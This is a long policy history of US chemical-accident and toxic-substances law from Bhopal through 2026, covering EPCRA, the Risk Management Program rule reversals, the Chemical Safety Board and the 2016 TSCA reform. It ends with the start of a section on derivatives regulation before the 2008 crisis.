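In 1984, preventing chemical accidents in the United States was largely up to the companies. No federal law required a plant to tell its neighbours what it stored, or to plan with the local fire department for a large release. Companies had to report spills of hazardous substances under the 1980 Superfund law, which taxed the oil and chemical industries to pay for cleaning up toxic waste dumps. The Clean Air Act covered toxic gases that factories emitted routinely, though the EPA had set limits for only a handful.

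Federal officials had come close to giving workers, at least, a right to know what they were handling. Eula Bingham, who ran the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) under President Carter, had prepared a rule, but the Reagan administration withdrew it in 1981. Bingham went home to Cincinnati, which a newspaper had recently called the cancer capital of the country, and suggested at a council hearing that the city pass its own law. Sandy Buchanan, who directed the campaign group Ohio Citizen Action, describes the two-year fight that followed, in which firefighters, unions and neighbourhood groups supported a law and Procter & Gamble and the chamber of commerce opposed it. The opponents rejected any law throughout, so they had no say in the wording once the council decided to pass one. Eight more Ohio cities copied the ordinance.

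New Jersey passed a statewide law in 1983. That November OSHA issued a narrower federal rule for workers in manufacturing, and chemical companies supported it partly because they expected it to override the state and city laws. This was the change of venue that Baumgartner and Jones describe. A proposal that had failed in Washington survived in cities and states, where its supporters refined it.

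Europe already had a law on major chemical accidents before Bhopal. In July 1976 a plant near Milan released dioxin, a very toxic by-product, over the town of Seveso. Nobody died at the time, but the authorities evacuated more than 700 people and slaughtered tens of thousands of animals. In 1982 the European Community adopted a law that became known as the Seveso directive. Firms holding listed chemicals above set quantities had to identify what could go wrong, show the authorities how they were controlling it and prepare emergency plans. Governments had to ensure that people living nearby knew what to do in an accident. In 1987, after Bhopal, the Community lowered the directive's thresholds for several gases, including methyl isocyanate. Stricter versions followed in 1996 and 2012.

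### Bhopal and Institute

Specialists had known of the danger at both plants. Union Carbide engineers listed serious hazards at Bhopal in 1982, and a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, published repeated warnings. In January 1985 Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman from California, released an internal company report, written three months before the Bhopal disaster, that warned of a possible runaway reaction in the tanks at Institute. Union Carbide maintained that its American plant was safe. It had stopped making methyl isocyanate there after Bhopal, spent several million dollars on new equipment and restarted in May.

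Bhopal alone did not give Waxman a majority. In late July 1985, the House Commerce Committee badly defeated him and other environmentalists over the renewal of Superfund (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Seventeen days later, on 11 August, a tank at Institute leaked a mixture containing aldicarb oxime, another pesticide ingredient. The leak killed no one, but about 135 people went to hospital, and the company was slow to raise the alarm.

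In some respects, the small leak at Institute fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the Bhopal catastrophe did. It threatened an identifiable American community and undercut the company's assurances about the plant most like the one in Bhopal. Peter Sandman, a risk communication specialist, notes that the law Congress passed in 1986 was billed as a response to both events. It is impossible to say how many votes Institute changed, but the leak made it much harder to argue that such accidents happened only abroad.

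Supporters of disclosure also had a bill to attach it to, because the tax that paid for Superfund was about to expire and Congress had to pass legislation. According to Buchanan, the committee that drafted the right-to-know provisions modelled them on the Ohio ordinances, including the requirement to give firefighters lists of stored chemicals, and campaigners delivered more than a million signatures in the autumn of 1985.

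One provision originated separately with David Sarokin and Warren Muir of the environmental research group INFORM, who wanted companies to publish the amounts of toxic chemicals they released in normal operation. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, credit a Senate aide, Ronald Outen, with turning the idea into legislative language, and name Robert Stafford, a moderate Republican, among the senators who negotiated it. The EPA and most environmental groups took little interest, because publishing numbers seemed a weak substitute for limits backed by penalties.

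Buchanan recalls that car makers feared figures on cancer-causing emissions would build support for a stronger Clean Air Act, and that John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who chaired the key House committee, backed an attempt to limit reporting to chemicals that do immediate harm. On 10 December 1985 the House voted 212 to 211 to include chemicals whose harm is delayed. The League of Conservation Voters' *1985 Scorecard Vote* cited the public outcry over Bhopal as the reason for the amendment, although the bill already covered acute poisons like the Bhopal gas. Supporters were using the disaster to pass a measure against a different harm, as supporters of the 1962 drug amendments had done with thalidomide.

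### What the 1986 Act requires

On 17 October 1986, 22 months after Bhopal, President Reagan signed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act as part of the Superfund renewal. The act has four main parts.

- Every state must have an emergency response commission, which appoints local committees of officials, firefighters, plant representatives, journalists and residents. Each committee writes a plan for chemical emergencies and reviews it every year.
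- A plant that holds more than a set quantity of an "extremely hazardous" substance must tell the state and take part in the planning. If it has a significant release, it must notify the state and local authorities at once.
- Plants must give the fire department and the local committee safety information on their hazardous chemicals and a yearly inventory of what they have on site.
- Manufacturers must report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release into air, water and land. The EPA publishes the results as the Toxics Release Inventory.

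The Act sets few limits on what a company may store or emit. For the inventory, a factory with ten or more full-time employees must report a listed chemical if it makes or processes 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or otherwise uses 10,000 pounds. Congress took the first list, of more than 300 chemicals, from lists that New Jersey and Maryland had already compiled. Companies may estimate their releases and choose the method, but they must report by factory and by chemical on a standard form, so anyone can compare two plants or follow one over time. Congress also required the EPA to make the data available by computer, which was unusual in 1986.

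### What the first figures did

In 1985 Waxman estimated that American industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and industry denounced the figure as paranoia. The first reports under the Act totaled 2.7 billion pounds. EPA's *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available* (1990) put releases of all kinds in the second year of reporting at 4.57 billion pounds, from 19,762 plants.

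Some companies promised cuts before regulators could require them. Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent from 1987 to 1992, according to a document about the chemical company Vista's environmental plan. Buchanan says that after the Akron newspaper named the manufacturer BF Goodrich on its front page as the city's biggest polluter, the company agreed to a 90 percent cut over three years. *The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990* (Grayson, 1992) describes a voluntary programme to halve releases of 17 priority chemicals by 1995, and the EPA used the data to recruit companies to it. The figures also strengthened the case for the stricter Clean Air Act of 1990, so the car makers had been right to worry.

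Reported releases fell by 46 percent between 1988 and 1999, but Graham and Miller warn against crediting publicity with the whole decline. Most of it came in the first five years, when companies could make cheap changes, and new air regulations and recycling prices also affected the totals. Companies mainly wanted to get off the lists of top polluters, which ranked them by pounds released and ignored how poisonous each chemical was. One study they cite attributed half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994 to changes on paper, such as reclassifying an activity. The inventory provided the first national picture of toxic pollution, but it did little directly to prevent another Bhopal because it covered mainly routine, lawful releases.

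### Accident prevention and the Chemical Safety Board

Congress turned to preventing accidents in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. By then, New Jersey, California and Delaware had passed their own accident-prevention laws, and an explosion in October 1989 at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, had killed 23 workers.

The amendments gave plants handling extremely hazardous substances a general duty to operate safely, and ordered OSHA and the EPA to write detailed rules. OSHA issued its standard, which protects workers, in 1992. The EPA's Risk Management Program, which protects people outside the plant, followed in 1996 and took full effect in 1999. A plant holding more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical must work out the worst release it could have, take steps to prevent it, plan its response and file a summary with the EPA.

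The third element was the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, an independent agency modelled on the agency that investigates air crashes. The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them. The Board finds the causes of accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or write rules. The Clinton administration decided that OSHA and the EPA could do the work and did not seek money for the Board, so it did not open until January 1998, more than seven years after Congress created it.

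In 2002 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported on reactive chemicals, which can explode or release toxic gas when they mix or overheat. It counted 167 serious accidents since 1980, which killed 108 people, and found that more than half involved substances not covered by OSHA or EPA rules. It urged both agencies to extend their coverage, but neither did.

### West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, which stored ammonium nitrate in wooden bins in a wooden building. Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser that can detonate in a fire. In 1947 a ship carrying it exploded at Texas City and killed more than 500 people. In West, about 30 tons exploded some 20 minutes after the first emergency call. The blast killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, injured more than 260 and wrecked a school, a nursing home and an apartment building.

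The EPA's Risk Management Program did not list ammonium nitrate. It covered the depot only because the depot also held ammonia, and the company's filing described a leak of that gas, not an explosion. Under the 1986 Act the company had told the state that it held up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, but the volunteer firefighters apparently did not know that the fertiliser could explode.

The West explosion met Birkland's conditions about as well as any event could, but no federal law followed. The bombing of the Boston Marathon two days earlier had taken much of the country's attention, the Republican majority in the House opposed new regulation, and no expiring tax forced Congress to pass a bill. President Obama instead used his existing powers to sign Executive Order 13650 on 1 August 2013, directing federal agencies to coordinate better with one another and with local responders and to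 review their rules.

The EPA published the resulting rule on 13 January 2017, a week before President Obama left office and almost four years after the West explosion. After a serious accident, a company would have to look for the root cause and hire an outside auditor. Refineries, chemical plants and paper mills would have to consider safer technologies, and plants would have to coordinate with local responders and share more information with the public.

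The rule did not add ammonium nitrate, which had destroyed much of West, to the list. The agency had chosen instead to strengthen the programme for the plants already in it. By contrast, the European Union extended the Seveso directive's coverage of the fertiliser in 2003, two years after an ammonium nitrate explosion in Toulouse killed about 30 people.

### The rule's reversals

The incoming Trump administration put the rule on hold almost at once. Industry groups had petitioned the EPA to reconsider it, partly because federal arson investigators had announced in May 2016, two days before public comments closed, that someone had set the West fire deliberately. The Chemical Safety Board had been unable to determine the cause. However the fire started, it led to an explosion because of the way the company stored its fertiliser, so the arson finding had limited bearing on the rule.

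In June 2017 the EPA postponed the rule until February 2019. Community groups, a union and several states sued, and in August 2018 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the delay. The Clean Air Act lets the agency suspend a rule for three months while it reconsiders, and the court held that the EPA could not avoid that limit by moving the starting date.

The 2017 rule took effect, but companies still had years to meet its main requirements. On 19 December 2019 the EPA repealed the requirements for outside audits, root-cause investigations and studies of safer technology, and kept modified requirements for coordination with responders. It argued that accidents were already declining under the 1996 rule and that enforcement against the few plants with bad records would achieve more than new duties for all plants. That was a reasonable argument about priorities, and it was stronger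 because the EPA could not estimate how many accidents the 2017 rule would have prevented.

The Biden administration restored much of the 2017 rule in March 2024 and went beyond it, for example by requiring some plants to adopt safer measures as well as study them. On 12 March 2025 the EPA, again under President Trump, announced that it would reconsider the 2024 rule. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on 24 February, proposes to weaken or remove many of the 2024 provisions, including those on safer technology. According to a summary on an Office of Management and Budget website, the changes would save companies $235 million to $242 million a year.

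Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* notes that several of the 2024 duties are not due to begin until May 2027. In August the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) expected a final rule before the end of the year, and in late September the campaign group Earthjustice, in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, still described the changes as a proposal. More than thirteen years after the explosion in West, the main requirements it prompted do not yet apply to any plant.

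### The Board in 2025 and 2026

The White House has also tried to close the Chemical Safety Board. Because the Clean Air Act establishes the Board, the White House cannot close it alone, as Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025) points out. It has instead asked Congress to stop the funding. By January 2026 it had made that request in five budgets, and Congress had refused every time. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026) reports votes of 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate for a bill that gave the Board $14 million.

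The Board's defenders include the industry it investigates. A spokesman for the American Chemistry Council, the main trade group, told The Spokesman-Review that "we value the work of the CSB and want to see it continue". Companies can learn from its reports without being penalised by it. Its weak powers probably help to keep it alive, but they also let companies ignore it. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026) reports that the owner of an Ohio resin plant, where an explosion killed a worker in 2021, did not answer letters from the Board, including one sent after the company pleaded guilty to a federal crime.

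Recent accidents have tested whether harm alone can return chemical safety to the policy agenda. In April 2026 a release of hydrogen sulfide at another company's plant in Institute killed two workers. On 26 May a tank collapsed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11. ABC7 Chicago's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026) reported that an inspection contractor had judged the tank unfit for continued service ten months earlier. The president's latest budget again proposed no money for the Board. Within days of the collapse, the local congresswoman, Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, was asking the administration to reconsider, OPB (2026) reported.

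*Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026) discusses the deaths alongside the EPA's plan to weaken its rule. The connection is looser than the headline implies, because the Board investigates accidents after they happen and the 2024 rule would not necessarily have covered the tank, since the Risk Management Program applies only to listed substances. By the autumn, the disaster had not stopped the EPA's proposal or led to a new federal law.

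### Statute and rule compared

The 1986 Act needed majorities in both houses and a president willing to sign it, and its best-known provision, the Toxics Release Inventory, passed by a single vote. Such conditions are rare, but repealing the Act would require them again. In 2006 the EPA, which runs the inventory, allowed more plants to file a short form without details of their releases, but Congress restored the old threshold in 2009. A later Congress had 172 PFAS, a family of very persistent industrial chemicals, added to the list, according to the EPA's *History of the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program (List)*.

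An agency can issue a rule without a vote in Congress, but it must have authority from Congress, publish a proposal, answer the comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. This let the Obama administration respond to the West explosion when Congress would not, but a later administration can undo a rule by the same procedure. The 2018 ruling stopped the EPA from shelving the 2017 rule without repealing it. Sixteen months later, the agency repealed most of it through the full procedure. Lawsuits have followed each new version, and Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) describes most of them as pending but dormant.

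The long deadlines for meeting the EPA's 2017 requirements made them easier to repeal. Few plants had spent much on compliance by then, so hardly any company stood to lose from the repeal, whereas DuPont would have lost if governments had abandoned the CFC phase-out.

The original 1996 rule has survived all these changes because Congress ordered the EPA to write one. The requirements that keep changing are those the agency chose to add. A future Congress could settle the matter by writing outside audits or safer-technology studies into the Clean Air Act, as it did with the accident-prevention programme.

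Statutes also have weak points. A government can underfund a body that it cannot abolish, as the Board's seven-year delay and yearly fight for money show, and a law can expire. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security required plants with dangerous chemicals to report them and guard against theft and attack, though West Fertilizer never reported its ammonium nitrate to the department. The programme's legal authority lapsed in July 2023, when the Senate failed to pass an extension.

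## Untested chemicals in products and the 2016 US reform

The laws Congress passed after Bhopal dealt with what factories stored and released. The chemicals in furniture, toys, paint and building materials came under an older law, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which lets the EPA demand tests of chemicals and restrict the dangerous ones. (Food, drugs, cosmetics and pesticides have their own laws.) The EPA made little use of these powers, and after losing a court case over asbestos in 1991 it almost stopped using them. Congress rewrote the Act in 2016, though nothing comparable to Bhopal had happened in the meantime.

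### Why the 1976 Act left most chemicals untested

A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA, which then had ninety days to object. The roughly 62,000 chemicals already on sale could stay on the market without any testing. In *Unreasonable Risk*, a history of the asbestos rule, law professor Rothschild (2023) points out that these older chemicals still make up the vast majority of those in use.

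The EPA could order tests of an existing chemical, but only after showing that it might be dangerous or that large amounts of it were reaching people. Often the agency would have needed the test results to justify asking for them. Each order also required its own regulation, which could take years. By 1991 the EPA had received results for only 22 chemicals, according to *Toxic Substances* (1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. By 2006, GAO found, the EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 chemicals. It had also asked companies to volunteer data on the roughly 2,800 chemicals they made or imported in the largest amounts, but for more than 200 of them, no company had agreed to do so.

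Oversight of new chemicals was only a little better, because the Act required companies to submit a notice but not to test the chemicals. About 700 came onto the market each year, and GAO's *Chemical Regulation* notes that companies generally did not test them for toxicity voluntarily.

Restricting a chemical was harder still. The EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk", a term the Act did not define. It also had to weigh the cost of acting and choose the least burdensome remedy that would work. A later GAO report, also titled *Toxic Substances*, lists five chemicals that the EPA had limited or banned since 1976. These include asbestos and CFCs, whose use in aerosols was banned in 1978 partly under this Act.

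### The asbestos ruling

Asbestos looked like the EPA's easiest case. By the 1960s scientists broadly agreed that the fibre caused cancer, and by a low estimate it killed 300,000 Americans over the twentieth century. The EPA announced in 1979 that it would use the Act against asbestos, had a panel review more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 issued a rule banning almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, which is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved.

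Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges objected that the EPA had compared a ban only with doing nothing, so it could not show that a milder measure would have failed. They also faulted it for leaving many of the health benefits out of its calculations, then using them as a "trump card" against any cost. For some products, the EPA had estimated exposure by analogy with similar products, and it disclosed this method only after the public hearings had closed. These faults were more likely to invalidate the rule than they would have been under most environmental laws, because the Act required courts to strike down a rule that lacked "substantial evidence", a stricter test than the usual one.

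The court sent the rule back for the EPA to reconsider, but the agency never reissued it. Rothschild found no later attempt to ban a chemical under the same section before Congress changed the law. Officials and campaigners concluded that the EPA could not ban any chemical under the Act if ten years of work and a 45,000-page record were not enough to ban asbestos.

Rothschild's archival work casts doubt on that conclusion. The Office of Management and Budget had fought the EPA for years over whether OSHA should deal with asbestos instead, and the EPA had refused to quantify many of the benefits. She argues that the EPA could have passed the cost test with information it already had. If so, the EPA's giving up did more to sideline the risk than the ruling did. This matters for the 2016 reform because its Democratic negotiators believed the cost test was the main thing to remove.

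### How the subject came back

Chemicals in consumer goods do not meet most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. Any harm builds up over years, and people can rarely trace an illness to a particular product, such as a sofa. Attention grew as findings accumulated, though none of them was decisive.

Biomonitoring, the measurement of chemicals in people's blood and urine, came first. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported on 27 chemicals in 2001 and on 212 in 2009. In 2005 the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, announced that it had found 287 industrial chemicals and pollutants in the umbilical cord blood of ten babies. Industry often pointed out that finding a chemical in the body does not show that it does harm at that level. But nobody had tested most of the chemicals, and the studies gave everyone a personal stake in that testing.

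Bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of hard plastics that can mimic the hormone oestrogen, became the best-known example. The Milwaukee Journal Sentinel investigated it at length from 2007, Canada moved to ban it from baby bottles in 2008, and several American states followed. The FDA, which regulates food containers, disagreed with campaigners about the danger, but it ended approval for BPA in baby bottles in 2012 at the request of the American Chemistry Council, by which time manufacturers had already stopped using it.

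Flame retardants had been a sidelined risk. In the late 1970s makers of children's pyjamas stopped using the retardant chlorinated tris after research suggested it could damage DNA. Three decades later chemists found it in the foam of baby products. In 2012 the Chicago Tribune reported that the retardants' manufacturers had funded a supposed citizens' group, and that its star witness, a burn surgeon, had told legislators about the deaths of babies who did not exist.

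Meanwhile the European Union had shifted the burden of proof to companies. Under REACH, its chemicals law in force since 2007, a company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data. American exporters had to comply, which made it harder for them to argue at home that such data would cost too much to produce.

The states probably did the most to change the politics. Rothschild counts more than 1,100 state laws on chemical hazards by the 2010s. A manufacturer cannot easily make one toy for Maine and another for Ohio, so it tends to reformulate for the strictest state and sell the result everywhere. Hasbro took BPA out of all its toys after Maine restricted it. A few legislatures could set policy for the whole country this way. Companies also had to follow fifty sets of lists, labels and deadlines.

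Manufacturers therefore stood to gain from a single federal rule that overrode state laws, even if it was stricter than the law in most states. The weak federal Act had suited them for decades, but it now worked against them because the EPA's inaction was the states' best argument for acting. Chemical companies had supported OSHA's 1983 rule for a similar reason, and AI developers now want Congress to override state AI laws. Industry's interest in a single federal rule gives campaigners something to bargain with, but only while states are free to legislate.

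### From Lautenberg's bills to a compromise

Frank Lautenberg, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, introduced the Kid-Safe Chemicals Act in 2005 and reintroduced versions of it, later called the Safe Chemicals Act, until 2013. The bills would have required companies to show that their chemicals were safe. By 2009 the EPA and the American Chemistry Council had each published principles for reform, so the main parties agreed that the 1976 Act needed replacing, though they agreed on little else. After the Tribune's articles, a Senate committee approved Lautenberg's bill in July 2012, but every Republican on the committee voted against it.

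On 22 May 2013 Lautenberg, then 89, and David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican with close ties to the chemical industry, introduced a much weaker bill. It kept "unreasonable risk" as the standard, required the EPA to review existing chemicals, and preempted state laws broadly. Lautenberg died twelve days later. Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat, took over the negotiations with Vitter, while Barbara Boxer of California, who chaired the committee, resisted any bill that would weaken her state's laws.

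The only event in these years that resembled a disaster was a spill in West Virginia. On 9 January 2014, a tank owned by Freedom Industries leaked about 10,000 gallons of MCHM, a coal-washing chemical, into the Elk River just upstream of Charleston's water intake. About 300,000 people could not use their tap water for days. The 1976 Act had allowed MCHM without testing, and health officials found hardly any published data on its toxicity.

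The spill clearly illustrated the Act's main defect, but it seems to have had little effect on the reform. The compromise bill was already eight months old when the spill happened, and Congress took another 29 months to pass it. A separate federal bill on storage tanks failed. West Virginia passed a tank law in 2014 but loosened it a year later. The clearest trace of the spill in the 2016 Act is a requirement that the EPA consider "storage near significant sources of drinking water" when it decides which chemicals to review first.

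### The bargain over state laws

The final bill passed the House by 403 votes to 12 and the Senate by voice vote, and President Obama signed it on 22 June 2016. The EPA must now review existing chemicals on a schedule, decide without considering cost whether each poses an unreasonable risk, and regulate those that do. It no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. It may order tests without first writing a regulation, and it must make a safety finding before a new chemical goes on sale.

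In exchange, Democrats accepted wider preemption of state rules, set out in the new section 18. The old Act also overrode state rules once the EPA had acted, but the EPA acted so rarely that this had little effect.

- When the EPA finds that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk, or issues a final rule restricting it, states may no longer restrict it for the uses and hazards that the EPA considered.
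- Once the EPA has set the scope of its review of a high-priority chemical, states may not adopt new restrictions on it until the review ends or its deadline passes. Negotiators called this the pause.
- States keep any restriction they adopted before 22 April 2016, and can go on acting under laws in force on 31 August 2003. The second date protects California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects.
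- States may still require companies to report and monitor chemicals, regulate them under air, water and waste laws, and enforce rules identical to the federal ones. Private lawsuits for injury can also continue.
- A state can ask for a waiver. The EPA must exempt it from the pause if it meets certain conditions, including having passed or proposed its restriction early enough.

The American Chemistry Council supported the deal, and so did the Environmental Defense Fund, which judged that a working federal programme justified the concessions. Attorneys general of several states, including New York and California, had objected to earlier versions, and the Environmental Working Group opposed the bill to the end. Their main complaint was that the pause could prevent a state with good evidence of harm from acting for about three years, while no federal protection existed either. The objections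 had some effect. The 2013 bill would also have blocked states from restricting chemicals that the EPA had set aside as low priority, but the final Act does not.

Rothschild thinks Democrats made the wrong bargain by giving up state powers in exchange for removing a cost test that had not caused the asbestos defeat. Her history is persuasive, but the new Act also sets deadlines and requires the agency to review chemicals. Without those requirements, a discouraged agency could have gone on doing nothing.

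### What the new Act has produced

The EPA had until June 2020 to evaluate its first ten chemicals. It finished one on time and the last in January 2021. It missed the deadline for all of the next twenty. GAO warned in 2023 that without better workforce planning the agency would probably keep struggling to find the staff to meet its deadlines.

In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American industry still imported. Most uses were to end within two years, but a nuclear waste site in South Carolina can keep its asbestos gaskets until 2037. The rule does not cover asbestos already in buildings. In 2025, under President Trump, the EPA told the Fifth Circuit that it would reconsider the ban, and the National Law Review reported that the court paused the case for the reconsideration, which could take thirty months. The agency then changed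 its mind, and *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court* (Borst, 2026) reports that its lawyers were arguing for the ban by June 2026.

The asbestos ban survived on 19 November, when the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to it in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026). Industry groups had argued that the ban went too far because the EPA's own exposure limit for workers during the phase-out showed that a milder rule would be enough. Unions and health groups wanted a stricter rule. The judges did not rule on either argument because no challenger had properly shown that the rule injured it or its members. In the commentary *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, the lawyer Gelman (2026) calls it the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal, in the same court that had struck down the earlier one.

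Two months earlier, on 15 September, another panel of that court had thrown out the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a paint-stripping solvent whose fumes have killed people in poorly ventilated rooms, along with the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. *The East Fork Decision*, a law firm's analysis (Bergeson, 2026), reports that the judges found the EPA's risk assessment unsupported by substantial evidence, a test the 2016 Act had kept. The ruling supports Rothschild's view that the reform did not solve problems with the quality of the EPA's analysis. It also suggests that the asbestos ban, though lawful, was lucky to survive.

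### The attempts to change it again

Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) reports that the EPA has also kept rewriting its procedure for reviewing chemicals. The Biden administration's 2024 version required the agency to consider every use of a chemical and reach one verdict on the chemical as a whole. In 2025 the agency proposed to judge each use separately, leave some uses out, and take account of protective equipment that workers may wear. Environmental groups, unions and fifteen state attorneys general objected, as did MAHA Action, a group aligned with the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., which told its followers to oppose the plan.

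The EPA's power to charge companies fees for running the programme was due to expire on 30 September 2026, which gave Congress an occasion to reopen the Act. Supporters of disclosure had used the expiring Superfund tax in much the same way in 1985. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chemicals in Commerce* (2026) sets out a Republican draft from January that would renew the fees for ten years, confine reviews largely to exposures "more likely than not" to create an unreasonable risk, and make the EPA choose cost-effective restrictions. The committee's summary lists no change to section 18. That section would thus still limit what states can regulate while the federal government did less in return, although states would be free to regulate any use that a review left out.

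A Senate draft followed in February and dealt mostly with speeding up approval of new chemicals. Toxic-Free Future (2026) and 155 other organisations opposed it, and E&E News' *Enthusiasm lacking for Senate Republican TSCA offering* reported that senators of both parties thought it needed work. By June, Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers’ Latest Effort to Revise Chemical Law Lacks Consensus* (2026) found far less agreement than in 2016, though both trade associations and health advocates complained that policy had swung back and forth under four administrations.

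A stopgap spending law signed on 2 September removed the deadline by extending the fees (Bergeson 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). After the Democrats won both houses in November, Aidala thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees for longer but would probably leave the rest of the Act alone (2026, *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*).

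## Financial derivatives before and after the 2008 crisis

Congress rewrote the chemicals law in 2016 without a disaster to prompt it, but it tightened the rules on financial derivatives only after one. In 2000 it exempted most privately negotiated derivatives from regulation, although federal auditors and the responsible regulator had both warned about them. It reversed that decision in 2010, after the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

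### How an unpaid contract spreads losses

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency, the price of oil or a company's debt. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, while others are over-the-counter, meaning that two parties negotiate the contract privately and each relies on the other to pay.

Interest-rate swaps make up most of the over-the-counter market. Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and related contracts, explained them to Congress in *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998). Her example was a firm that has borrowed at a variable rate and fears that rates will rise. Suppose the firm owes $100 million and agrees to pay a dealer 5 percent a year on that sum, while the dealer agrees to pay it the market rate. If the market rate rises to 7 percent, the dealer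 owes the firm a net $2 million a year, which offsets the rise in its interest bill. The $100 million, called the notional amount, never changes hands. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) put the notional amount of swaps and similar contracts in mid-1997 at $28.7 trillion, and their market value at about 3 percent of that.

A credit default swap works like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Before 2008, sellers did not have to keep reserves for claims, as insurers do, and buyers did not have to own the debt.

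1. A pension fund owns $100 million of a builder's bonds and pays a bank $1 million a year to protect them.
2. The bank buys the same protection from an insurer for $900,000. It keeps the difference and seems to bear no risk.
3. The builder defaults, and its bonds fall to 40 cents on the dollar. The bank now owes the pension fund $60 million and expects $60 million from the insurer.
4. The insurer has sold the same protection to five banks, so it owes $300 million. It has only $100 million, and each bank gets $20 million.
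5. The bank is $40 million short and has $25 million of capital. It fails too, and the pension fund gets at most $45 million of its $60 million.

The pension fund has lost $15 million because an insurer it never dealt with failed. In a real market, the trouble would start sooner, because lenders could not see which banks had bought protection from the insurer and would avoid all banks.

Exchanges limit this danger by requiring margin, which is money each party hands over as security and tops up when prices move against it. They also use a clearinghouse, which becomes the counterparty to both sides of every contract and shares out the loss if a member fails. In the example, the insurer would have had to start adding margin when the builder's bonds began to fall. But a seller that has to keep adding margin may run out of cash long before any borrower defaults.

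### The losses and warnings of 1994

In 1993 the CFTC exempted swaps from most of its rules if large, sophisticated parties negotiated them individually. It kept its powers against fraud and manipulation. The exemption did not cover swaps that went through a clearinghouse, so the rules discouraged clearing, the main safeguard.

American interest rates rose sharply in 1994, and several users of derivatives lost heavily. Procter & Gamble and Gibson Greetings accused Bankers Trust, which had sold them the contracts, of misleading them. In December Orange County, California, went bankrupt, and its broker, Merrill Lynch, later paid $400 million to settle the county's claims.

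In the early 1990s, fifteen dealers handled most of the over-the-counter derivatives business in the United States, and they traded constantly with one another. GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (May 1994) warned Congress that if one of them failed or suddenly stopped trading, the others would be exposed and the government would probably have to intervene. It recommended federal oversight of all the major dealers, including those that belonged to securities firms and insurance companies. In 2008, the government had to rescue AIG, an insurance company with a derivatives affiliate of this kind.

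Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1994, but none passed. Five large dealers adopted voluntary standards for selling derivatives, and banking regulators preferred to rely on the industry's own controls. The losses probably also led people to mistake the problem for one of dishonest selling, because the victims could sue the firms that had sold them the contracts, and some recovered part of their money. No dealer had failed, and nobody had yet seen losses pass from one firm to the next.

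### Born's questions

Born took over the CFTC in 1996. On 7 May 1998 the agency issued a consultation paper, called a concept release, in which it asked whether the 1993 exemptions still suited a market that had more than doubled since 1994. It also asked about registering dealers, capital, record-keeping, reporting, and letting swaps use clearinghouses. The CFTC said it had no result in mind, would consider looser rules as well as stricter ones, and would apply any change only to future contracts.

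Opposition began before the paper appeared. *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, describes a telephone call in which Lawrence Summers, a senior Treasury official, told Born that he had 13 bankers in his office. On the day of publication, Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary, Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Arthur Levitt, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), issued a joint statement expressing "grave concerns". They doubted that the CFTC had any authority over swaps and said they were prepared to ask Congress for legislation.

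Their main argument was about legal certainty. Federal law banned futures contracts outside exchanges unless the CFTC had exempted them. If swaps might be futures, a party losing money on a swap could ask a court to declare it void. The U.S. Treasury told Congress that the paper had cast "the shadow of regulatory uncertainty over an otherwise thriving market" and could make American firms less competitive with foreign ones.

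The legal worry was real, but Congress could have declared existing contracts valid without stopping the CFTC from asking how the market worked. Born replied that her paper did not change the status of any contract, and that her staff had looked for signs of disruption and found none. She also quoted Greenspan, one of her opponents, who had said on the day of the joint statement that nobody would know how vulnerable the derivatives market was "until we have it really tested".

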